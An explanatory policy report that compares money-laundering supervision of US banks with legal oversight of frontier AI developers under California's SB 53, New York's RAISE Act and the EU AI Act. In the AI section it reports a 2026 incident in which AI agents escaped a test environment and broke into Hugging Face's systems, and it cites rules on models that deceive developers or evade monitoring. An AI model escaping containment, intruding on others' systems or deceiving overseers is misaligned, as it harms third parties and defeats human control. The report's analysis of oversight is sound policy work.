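# What enforcement actions after bank compliance failures teach about supervising AI developers

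## How banks are policed for money laundering, and how to tell whether a bank has changed

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear lawful. Most countries require banks to watch for it. Since the early 2000s regulators, above all in the United States, have acted against banks that did so poorly or hardly at all, by fining them, ordering them to repair their systems, sending in outside monitors and, in a few cases, stopping them from growing. That history is relevant to how governments should oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like a bank, an AI developer is best placed to search its own business for a rare and serious harm, and pays for the search itself. The main question is whether these measures changed what banks do, which is harder to find out than the size of the fines.

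A drug dealer who bought a flat with $180,000 in small notes would face questions from the seller, the tax office and eventually the police. So the dealer gives the cash to the owner of a furniture shop, who deposits it in the shop's bank account over some weeks as if customers had paid it for sofas. The owner then wires the money to a foreign "supplier" that the dealer secretly owns. The dealer brings it back as the supplier's trading profit and buys the flat.

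The scheme needs a bank to take the cash and send the wire. The bank sees both transactions, while the police see neither unless they already suspect someone, which is the practical reason for making banks watch for laundering. The main US law, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970, and the USA Patriot Act overhauled banks' role after the attacks of September 2001 (Berry, *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation*, 2026). American banks are especially exposed because so much of the world's trade runs through dollar payments, according to *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards in this field. The dealer's trade is only one source of the money. Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026) also lists fraud, cybercrime, human trafficking,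 corruption and tariff evasion among the most common threats.

The bank pays for the search, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Congress more or less conceded this in 2020, when it told regulators to take into account that banks spend private money on compliance for public as well as private benefit. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, repeats this provision in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The furniture shop is also a paying customer, so a bank left alone would probably search less than the public would want.

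### The five parts of a programme

Every US bank must run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, meaning the policies, staff, software, testing and training it needs to detect and report suspected laundering. FinCEN sets out the legal requirements in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America, which drew a fine that Meizlish (2026), in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*, puts in its headline. A programme has five parts:

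1. Policies, procedures and controls, for example a rule on when a branch must ask where cash came from.
2. Independent testing of whether the bank complies.
3. One or more named people who coordinate and monitor compliance from day to day.
4. Training for the staff who need it.
5. Customer due diligence. The bank finds out what each account is for, builds a risk profile of the customer, watches transactions for anything suspicious and keeps its information up to date.

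In April 2026 FinCEN proposed merging the fifth part into the first, which would leave four parts and keep the same due diligence duties. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In late October the *Quarterly* still described the agencies' rules as proposals.

FinCEN also proposes to separate "establishing" a programme (designing it and keeping the design current) from "maintaining" it (carrying it out), and this matters more than the renumbering. A bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. What staff and systems actually do (internal risk practice, for short) can come to differ greatly from written policies, and a regulator who reads only the policies will miss the difference.

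### From alert to report

Suppose the bank's profile of the furniture shop shows sales of about $15,000 a month, nearly all by card. One week the owner deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday, at three different branches. The next Monday the owner wires $27,500 to the foreign supplier.

Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so three deposits just under that amount look odd. A large bank runs software that compares payments with patterns of this kind and with each customer's profile. If a customer makes repeated cash deposits below the reporting threshold and then wires money abroad, the software adds an alert to a queue.

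An analyst reviews the alert. Analysts close most alerts at this stage, with a note on why the activity is innocent. In this case the analyst finds no innocent explanation and passes the case to an investigator. The investigator pulls the account-opening papers and older transactions, looks up the supplier, and may have the branch ask the owner for an invoice. The investigator finds no website for the supplier and no sign that it trades in furniture.

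The investigator then has a legal question to answer. As FinCEN sets out the rule, a bank must report transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the funds come from illegal activity, or someone is trying to disguise that they do;
- someone has designed the transaction to evade the Act's reporting or record-keeping requirements;
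- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The shop's wire probably meets all three. The bank does not have to prove a crime. Because the standard includes "reason to suspect", a bank also cannot defend itself by saying that nobody there suspected anything if the facts in its own files would have made a reasonable person suspicious. Splitting the wire into six smaller ones would not take it below $5,000, because the amounts are added together.

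The investigator writes a suspicious activity report, a confidential account of who did what and why it looks wrong, and the bank files it with FinCEN for law enforcement to use. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file from when it first detects facts that may justify a report. An alert by itself does not normally start that period, so a bank with thousands of unread alerts can leave suspicious activity unreported for a long time before the 30 days begin. This is one reason examiners care about backlogs.

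The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It also has to decide whether to keep the account, and closing accounts carries risk too. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) cites reports that federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest banks over whether they had dropped clients for political reasons.

Any step in this process can fail. The software may not cover wires from that branch, alerts may wait six months for review, the investigator may have forty other cases, or the customer's profile may have so little detail that no transaction looks unusual. From outside the bank, these failures look the same because in each case no report arrives.

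### Who enforces the rules

FinCEN has overall authority over the Bank Secrecy Act and can impose civil fines, but it largely leaves examining banks to the banking agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also part of the Treasury, covers national banks, including most of the best-known banks. The Federal Reserve covers banks' parent companies and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers the other insured state banks. Among the federal bodies, only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. New York's Department of Financial Services licenses state banks and many of the New York branches of foreign banks, and it can fine them without waiting for federal regulators. Several authorities can therefore penalize a bank for the same failure.

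Unlike most regulators, the banking agencies supervise firms, which means that officials watch each firm continuously, see its confidential information and have discretion to act on it. In *Why Supervise Banks?*, Menand (2021) describes agencies with such extensive powers that they rarely use them, and settle almost everything in private letters and conversations. FinCEN's April proposal would slightly reduce the agencies' independence by requiring them to give FinCEN's director 30 days to comment before any significant AML action, unless the matter is urgent.

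### How the pressure rises

The OCC describes its steps in *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), its enforcement manual. With the criminal step added, the usual order is this:

1. A confidential finding: an examiner, the official who inspects the bank, writes to its board and managers about one weakness and what they must correct, in a notice that US agencies usually call a "matter requiring attention".
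2. An informal agreement: the bank and the agency sign a memorandum of understanding, which stays secret and does not bind the bank in law, although ignoring it strengthens the case for something harsher.
3. A consent order: the bank's board accepts, without a trial, a binding and usually public order that lists the repairs and that a federal court can enforce.
4. A fine: the authorities impose a civil money penalty, for which FinCEN has to show a wilful violation, though reckless disregard of the law is enough to count as wilful.
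5. A criminal settlement: the bank pleads guilty or signs a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the bank keeps its promises, sometimes under the eye of an outside monitor, as at HSBC.
6. Loss of licence: the agencies can end a bank's deposit insurance, revoke its charter or put it into receivership, and wilfully violating a consent order is itself a ground for receivership.

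The OCC aims for the least intervention that will fix the problem, and usually lets a bank try to correct it before escalating. Money laundering cases tend to escalate faster than others. The agency does not generally offer a memorandum of understanding to a bank that has committed a substantive violation of law, and a weak AML programme is often such a violation. In some Bank Secrecy Act cases, the law requires the OCC to issue an order. According to *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC's manual on findings, this can apply when a bank fails to correct on time a violation that examiners had already reported.

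In 2026, regulators narrowed the grounds for the first step, an examiner's finding. Under a joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC, examiners may issue a finding only for an actual violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that meets one of three conditions. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threaten the deposit insurance fund (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026). The rule took effect on 2 November (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

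Examiners can still issue a finding when an AML failure breaks the law, but they may not be able to issue one as an early warning. For example, an examiner might see that a bank's alert software is ageing and will start to miss suspicious payments within a year or two. Because no violation has happened yet, unless the weakness also threatens the bank's finances, the examiner can only offer an "observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

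### Four levels of change

Banks under an order always say they have changed, and they can usually point to some change. A four-level scale helps to sort these claims.

| Level | What counts as improvement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | More investigators, better software, a bigger budget | A bank can buy all of this and use it badly |
| Process | Staff review alerts on time; someone other than the people who made a repair has tested it | Staff can clear a backlog by closing alerts carelessly |
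| Outcomes | The bank handles less criminal money | The criminals may simply have changed banks |
| Durability | The bank does not relapse after the order ends | A relapse can take years to come to light |

Resources are the easiest level to verify but the weakest evidence that a bank has changed. Most of an examiner's work concerns process, which includes remediation (correcting the weaknesses that an order names) and validation (independently testing whether a repair works). A bank can do well on both levels and still send the furniture shop's wire if its software looks for outdated laundering patterns.

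Supervision is meant to improve outcomes, but nobody has a good measure of them. The number of suspicious activity reports is a poor measure because a rise might mean that the bank has become more alert, has taken on more criminal customers, or has started to report anything doubtful to protect itself.

Once OCC examiners have confirmed that a repair is in place and effective, they must close the finding, and they may not hold it open to see whether the repair lasts. If the same problem returns within roughly three years, they can mark the new finding as a repeat. There is a case for closing findings promptly, because those that stay open for years tie up a bank's managers and the agency's examiners, and they blur the line between a bank that has fixed its problem and one that hasn't. But a closed finding is very little evidence that a repair will last, even though it shows that examiners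 confirmed the repair. A relapse can also stay hidden for years. The conduct in FinCEN's 2026 order against Bank of America began no later than January 2018.

### Why the evidence is thin

Most of the supervisory record is secret. Banks may not reveal examiners' findings or memorandums of understanding, and suspicious activity reports are also confidential. The OCC did not publish the manual on how examiners write findings until August 2026 (OCC, 2026). The public sees orders, fines and settlements, mostly from cases where confidential measures had failed.

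In a 2024 speech, *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, called supervision "asymmetric" because people notice when a bank fails but not when one stays out of trouble. Hsu's example was the 2022 crypto crash, which wiped out $2 trillion in market value and bankrupted several crypto platforms but left banks largely unaffected. Hsu attributed this to long supervision of what banks were doing with crypto, not to luck. That may well be right, but Hsu led the agency taking the credit, and there is no comparison group of similar banks without examiners.

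The banks that received orders are also not a random sample. Regulators tend to act when a bank is at its worst, and it would often have improved somewhat anyway, which makes the order look more effective than it was. But the OCC may hold back from escalating where managers have a record of fixing problems or have already begun. If so, the banks under orders will include a disproportionate share with reluctant or incapable managers, and orders may look less effective than confidential findings because they were used in harder cases. The agency also moves faster against large and complex banks, so the public cases are better evidence about those banks than about small lenders.

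Authorities rarely use one tool at a time. HSBC had a monitor, a deferred prosecution agreement, large fines and orders from its regulators. If such a bank improves, the cause could be any of these, new executives, or embarrassment over press coverage. Accounts from inside a bank sometimes show which demand the bank made a particular change in response to, but they can't show what would have happened without that demand.

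Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so nobody can say what share of it a given bank stops. The nearest thing to an outside grade is FATF's evaluation of whole countries. In 2016 FATF called the American system well developed and robust, but with serious gaps in access to information about who really owns companies. The next evaluation, for which FATF (2026) dates the assessors' visit to March 2026, was more critical. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that FATF and two other international bodies concluded that the country was falling short. These evaluations cover laws, police, courts and company registers as well as banks, so their results can't be attributed to any one bank or order.

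Changes in the rules also make it harder to tell whether a bank has changed. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a business customer's owners every time the customer opens another account. In November, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it proposed further changes, including to how often banks must collect this information. If a bank then spots fewer sham suppliers, an outsider cannot tell whether its staff have grown careless or are only asking about owners less often, as the rules now allow.

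## What frontier AI developers must do now, and who can check

Bank examiners can ask for a customer's file and read it, but no US law gives officials the same access to a frontier AI developer's safety work. The largest developers have had US legal duties about severe risks only since January 2026. Most of these duties require them to write, publish and report, and the developers decide much of what the documents contain.

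Two state laws set most of the duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and changed its start date from 90 days after the bill became law to 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A third law, Illinois's SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

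Both the California and New York laws cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that raised billions from investors and trained a dangerous model but sold nothing would therefore escape most of the law.

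### What a safety framework contains

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model reaches a risk threshold. California and New York require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the New York text describes the requirements in both states.

The developer must describe in detail how it handles ten matters. Four of them form a sequence:

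1. It defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them.
2. It applies safeguards that depend on the test results.
3. It reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company.
4. It revisits the framework and states what would trigger an update.

The other six cover outside standards, third-party risk assessments, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

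"Catastrophic" here covers only the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

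### When a developer has to keep to its own rules

New York's legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The new laws make those frameworks binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply with it is itself a violation, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

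Suppose a developer's framework requires outside testers to spend four weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards before release if the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. One of its models reaches that threshold, but a competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases the model after two weeks of testing. The developer has broken the law, even if the safeguards turn out to be excellent.

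But the developer could have complied with its framework by first rewriting the rule to require two weeks. The law would oblige it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody would have to approve either. A developer whose original rule called for "appropriate external testing" would have been even safer, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that two weeks was inappropriate. The duty is therefore easiest to enforce against the companies that made the most precise promises.

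A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule covers a developer that releases a model early and then tells the public that it followed its framework, but not one that openly adopts a weak framework.

FinCEN's proposed distinction between establishing a programme and maintaining it fits this arrangement well. The states police whether a developer follows its framework but leave the framework's design almost entirely to the developer. A bank has less freedom because the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations set what an AML programme must achieve. An examiner can object that a bank's alert software is inadequate even if the bank runs it exactly as its policies require.

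### What the authorities get to see

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

Authorities also receive information that the public does not. A large developer must send New York a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it and the office agree on another schedule. California requires similar reports to its Office of Emergency Services. These reports are the closest American equivalent to the private information that a bank supervisor sees, but the developer writes them and officials cannot examine the material behind them.

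Incident reports are the other main source of information. New York requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's. Would the company have to report such an event? New York's definition, which follows California's, has four branches:

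- someone gains access to model weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

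If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, only the fourth branch could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived anyone or had merely found a gap in the safeguards. An AI developer may therefore not have to report that its software broke into another company's systems, even though a bank has to report a suspicious transfer of $5,000.

### New York's AI office is inside its bank regulator

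New York has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which fines banks and has placed monitors inside them. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Like the OCC, it will fund itself by charging the firms it oversees.

The office is very new. In September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, state attorney general Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and said hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI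 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is a little like a bank licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act sets no safety test that a developer could fail. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

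DIGIT has broad rulemaking power but much narrower enforcement power, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority as broad in both areas. DIGIT can require more reporting, including information after an incident. It can itself fine developers only over registration, false information in the disclosure statement and unpaid charges, and the attorney general has to sue over everything else. The Act gives DIGIT no express power to demand internal documents, inspect a developer, or order it to fix a weakness or hold back a risky model. Each developer must name three contacts to receive the office's questions, but the Act sets no specific penalty for an unhelpful answer.

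The state is also opening a centre for "independent" testing of frontier systems, which will also train safety experts, according to Spangler (2026) in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. The centre could supply the technical skill that a small office in a financial regulator lacks, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to their models.

### Europe has stronger powers

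The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

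These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them from 2 August 2026 (Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, lists the same date). The Commission's proposed postponements of November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and did not change the dates for models.

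The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model through an interface or with access to the source code. It can then require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also hold talks in which the developer offers to reduce a risk, and make that offer binding, which would be close to a consent order.

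Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to write safety frameworks much like the American ones and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Even so, the power to test a model is narrower than a bank examiner's power. A test can show that safeguards fail, but it is unlikely to reveal that managers ignored the safety team's warning about the failure.

### Washington and London rely on voluntary promises

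No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Spangler reports that the order also announced a task force to bring such cases. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes Congress or a court. Skadden note that Congress had already failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. New York is still building its office, but the threat of a legal challenge gives developers some reason to wait before spending much on compliance.

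In place of legal duties, companies have begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel a company to produce documents and can act against deceptive claims, so it is useful after a company breaks a promise. It does not supervise AI developers the way the OCC supervises banks.

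A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system. This requirement would be useful because an order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out.

Britain has no statute on frontier models either. Its AI Security Institute tests them, with access that developers grant voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according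 to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now the proposals give British officials no new power over developers.

The table is current as of early December 2026. "General law" means powers that exist apart from the AI statutes, such as powers to act against deception.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act | US federal government | UK |
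|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No frontier AI statute | No frontier AI statute |
| Who must comply | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What they publish or report | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, plus registration | Technical documentation, serious incidents | No statutory reports | No statutory reports |
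| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration and charges | European Commission, through the AI Office | FTC, for deception | Nobody |
| Can it demand documents? | Yes, by subpoena under general law | Attorney general can under general law; DIGIT has no express power | Yes | FTC can, in an investigation | No |
| Can it inspect? | No | No | It can test the model | No | Only with consent |
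| Can it order repairs? | Through a court, under general law | Through a court, under general law | Yes | FTC can seek changes to deceptive practices | No |
| Can it restrict a model? | Through a court, under general law | Same; the Act also bars unregistered large developers | Yes | No specific power | No |

### California is the first to go to court

Only California has taken a developer to court over the July break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident by September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An American authority can therefore obtain a developer's internal records, but it has to open a case first, and in this one the harm had already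 happened.

Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance. California could have brought both kinds of legal claim before SB 53 existed, so winning on them would show little about whether the new law works. They may still be more useful than claims under SB 53, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to end it, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties.

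New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act before January. The EU has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is little time to request documents, test a model and reach a decision.

### Which steps of the bank escalation exist

Measured against the six steps that a US bank faces, the arrangements for AI developers are thinnest at the bottom:

1. Confidential findings do not exist in the United States or Britain, because no official examines developers routinely. The EU's AI Office could produce something similar after testing a model.
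2. Informal agreements exist in the loose sense that companies make voluntary promises to governments. Only the EU has a formal procedure for such talks, with stronger powers behind it.
3. Consent orders have no equivalent in the two state AI laws. A state could obtain one in effect by settling a lawsuit on terms that a court then enforces, and the EU can make a developer's commitments binding.
4. Fines exist in California and the EU, and will exist in New York from January.
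5. Criminal settlements have no special basis, since neither state law creates a crime. Prosecutors would have to use ordinary criminal law, for example on fraud or hacking.
6. Loss of licence does not exist because no developer needs a licence. The EU's power to withdraw a model comes nearest, and it removes one product without closing the company.

An American authority that suspects a weakness at an AI developer must start with a request that the company can decline, or with a subpoena or a lawsuit. At a bank, an examiner would usually have written to the board long before that point. Such early steps take less effort and can correct a fault before anyone is hurt, without the need to prove a violation in court.

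State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 in New York at the end of October. According to StateScoop, the bill would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices, let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity. It would also close the gap for companies without revenue by covering those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. The bill is still a proposal, and DIGIT has not yet enforced the first RAISE Act.

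## Continuous examination: officials with access to the firm

The state-licensed examiners in New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill would be new to AI, but American banks have long had examiners. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo traces the practice to state governments in the early 1800s. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor in charge of supervision, doubts that it works well today.

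For a long time, examiners visited a bank about once a year and assessed its loans as they stood that day. In the early 1990s the agencies began to examine how each bank managed its risks, as Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser explain in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016). Examination of the biggest banks now continues all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve kept a team of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank groups. The OCC puts staff in the offices of large banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so supervisors probably don't need to be based at the bank.

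### A year at one bank

1. The team plans the year. It ranks the bank's businesses by risk and picks some to examine in depth. For money laundering it reads the bank's own risk assessment and independent tests first, because where those are poor the examiners have to do more testing themselves.
2. It asks for documents. Large banks send in reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and reading them takes up most of the team's time. An in-depth examination adds a long request list, for example the rules in the alert software, the age of every unread alert and the file on every alert that staff closed in the past six months.
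3. Examiners interview people, from directors down to analysts. They may ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision, which no standard report covers.
4. They test transactions, which means taking a sample of files and doing the bank's work again.
5. They write up their findings, usually with a timetable for each repair.
6. They follow up. The bank drafts a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. A bank that falls behind risks harsher enforcement, which can include restrictions on its growth, dividends or mergers.

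Reading a bank's policies can't replace transaction testing. Suppose an analyst had closed the furniture shop's alert with the note "cash business, fits profile". The bank's statistics would look fine, since the analyst closed the alert on time. But an examiner who pulled the file would see that the profile lists nearly all the shop's sales as card sales. One bad closure proves little, but if the examiner picks 60 closed alerts at random and 12 have faults like this, then probably about a fifth of the bank's closures are unsound. At a bank that closes 50,000 alerts a year, that would be about 10,000 unsound closures.

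Examiners also give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and means it needs approval to change directors or senior managers. Agencies can hold up a merger over doubts about management, and Tarullo notes that banks may become much more diligent when they have a merger pending. Much of an examiner's influence therefore comes from things the bank wants from the agency, whereas AI developers currently want very little from their regulators.

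### What examiners found at HSBC before 2012

Examiners had all this access to HSBC's US bank, and for years it made little difference. The OCC became the bank's main supervisor in July 2004. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations went through the examination files and, in a July 2012 report, counted 83 AML matters requiring attention that examiners had sent the bank. Yet until 2010 the OCC took no enforcement action, formal or informal, against the bank over money laundering, and its senior officials turned down examiners' recommendations for cease-and-desist orders. The first order came in October 2010, after the OCC had learned of law enforcement investigations into money moving through the bank. By then the bank had more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts.

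The examiners did find the weaknesses, and the subcommittee attributed the delay to practices within the OCC. Examiners looked at one business unit at a time, and nobody assessed the AML programme as a whole. The agency also treated AML as part of consumer compliance, so a bad AML programme hardly affected the bank's overall rating.

The OCC's third habit, which may have done the most damage, was to record serious gaps in the programme as matters requiring attention when it could have cited violations of law. The OCC has a legal duty to issue an order over an uncorrected violation, but that duty may never arise if nobody records the violation. Thomas Curry, who had become head of the OCC in 2012, opened his prepared testimony to the subcommittee by saying that its staff had identified important concerns about the OCC's oversight and enforcement as well as about HSBC (*Statement of Thomas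 J. Curry*, 2012).

The 2026 rule on findings would change how a case like HSBC's unfolds, but it is hard to say in which direction. Examiners would now have to either call the bank's weaknesses violations, which might force an order years earlier, or downgrade them to observations. The agency's senior officials were reluctant to act in the 2000s, so they might well have preferred observations.

### What happened when the examiners left

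Agencies send more examiners to riskier banks, so simply comparing heavily examined banks with others would make examination look harmful. An office move in 1983 happened to avoid this problem.

Regional offices supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which mostly made home mortgages. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, mainly to be easier to reach and for reasons unrelated to the S&Ls' health. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two of the remaining eleven worked in the field. Those two split a district of 550,000 square miles and almost 500 S&Ls.

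*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered S&Ls in this district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them faced the same federal rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation. Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day.

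As a share of assets, risky property investments rose on average about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than in other districts, and more than 7 points more at the peak in late 1985. The S&Ls also grew 15–21% more and used accounting devices to overstate their capital. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection drive, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the gap in supervision, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund.

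The effect also shows up in a comparison of Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, so the Texas oil boom and bust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, show no such rise. This is about as convincing as evidence on supervision gets. But it compares normal supervision with almost none, so it is weak evidence on whether a bank with 20 examiners would behave better with 25.

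American agencies are now cutting examiners on purpose. Tarullo cites 2025 press reports that the Federal Reserve planned to reduce its supervision staff by 30% and that the OCC was also losing jobs. These cuts leave far more people in place than the two in Dallas, so what happened in 1983 is a poor guide to the size of the effect, though a better guide to its direction.

Hirtle and colleagues studied the opposite case, banks that get extra attention. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank supervises the bank groups in its district and concentrates on the largest. In 2014 the largest group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be a top priority in one district and a low priority in another. Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks on size, complexity and type of business. They used confidential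 time sheets to confirm that the top-ranked banks received more than twice the examiner hours that their characteristics would predict.

The closely watched banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and steadier earnings. Examiner hours that were 20% higher were associated with earnings that were 9–10% less volatile. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower. The matching is the weak point, because being the biggest bank in a region may bring loyal customers or weak competitors, which would also make a bank safer. Hirtle and colleagues concede that they can't fully exclude this. The sample also leaves out the giant banks, because no banks elsewhere resembled them.

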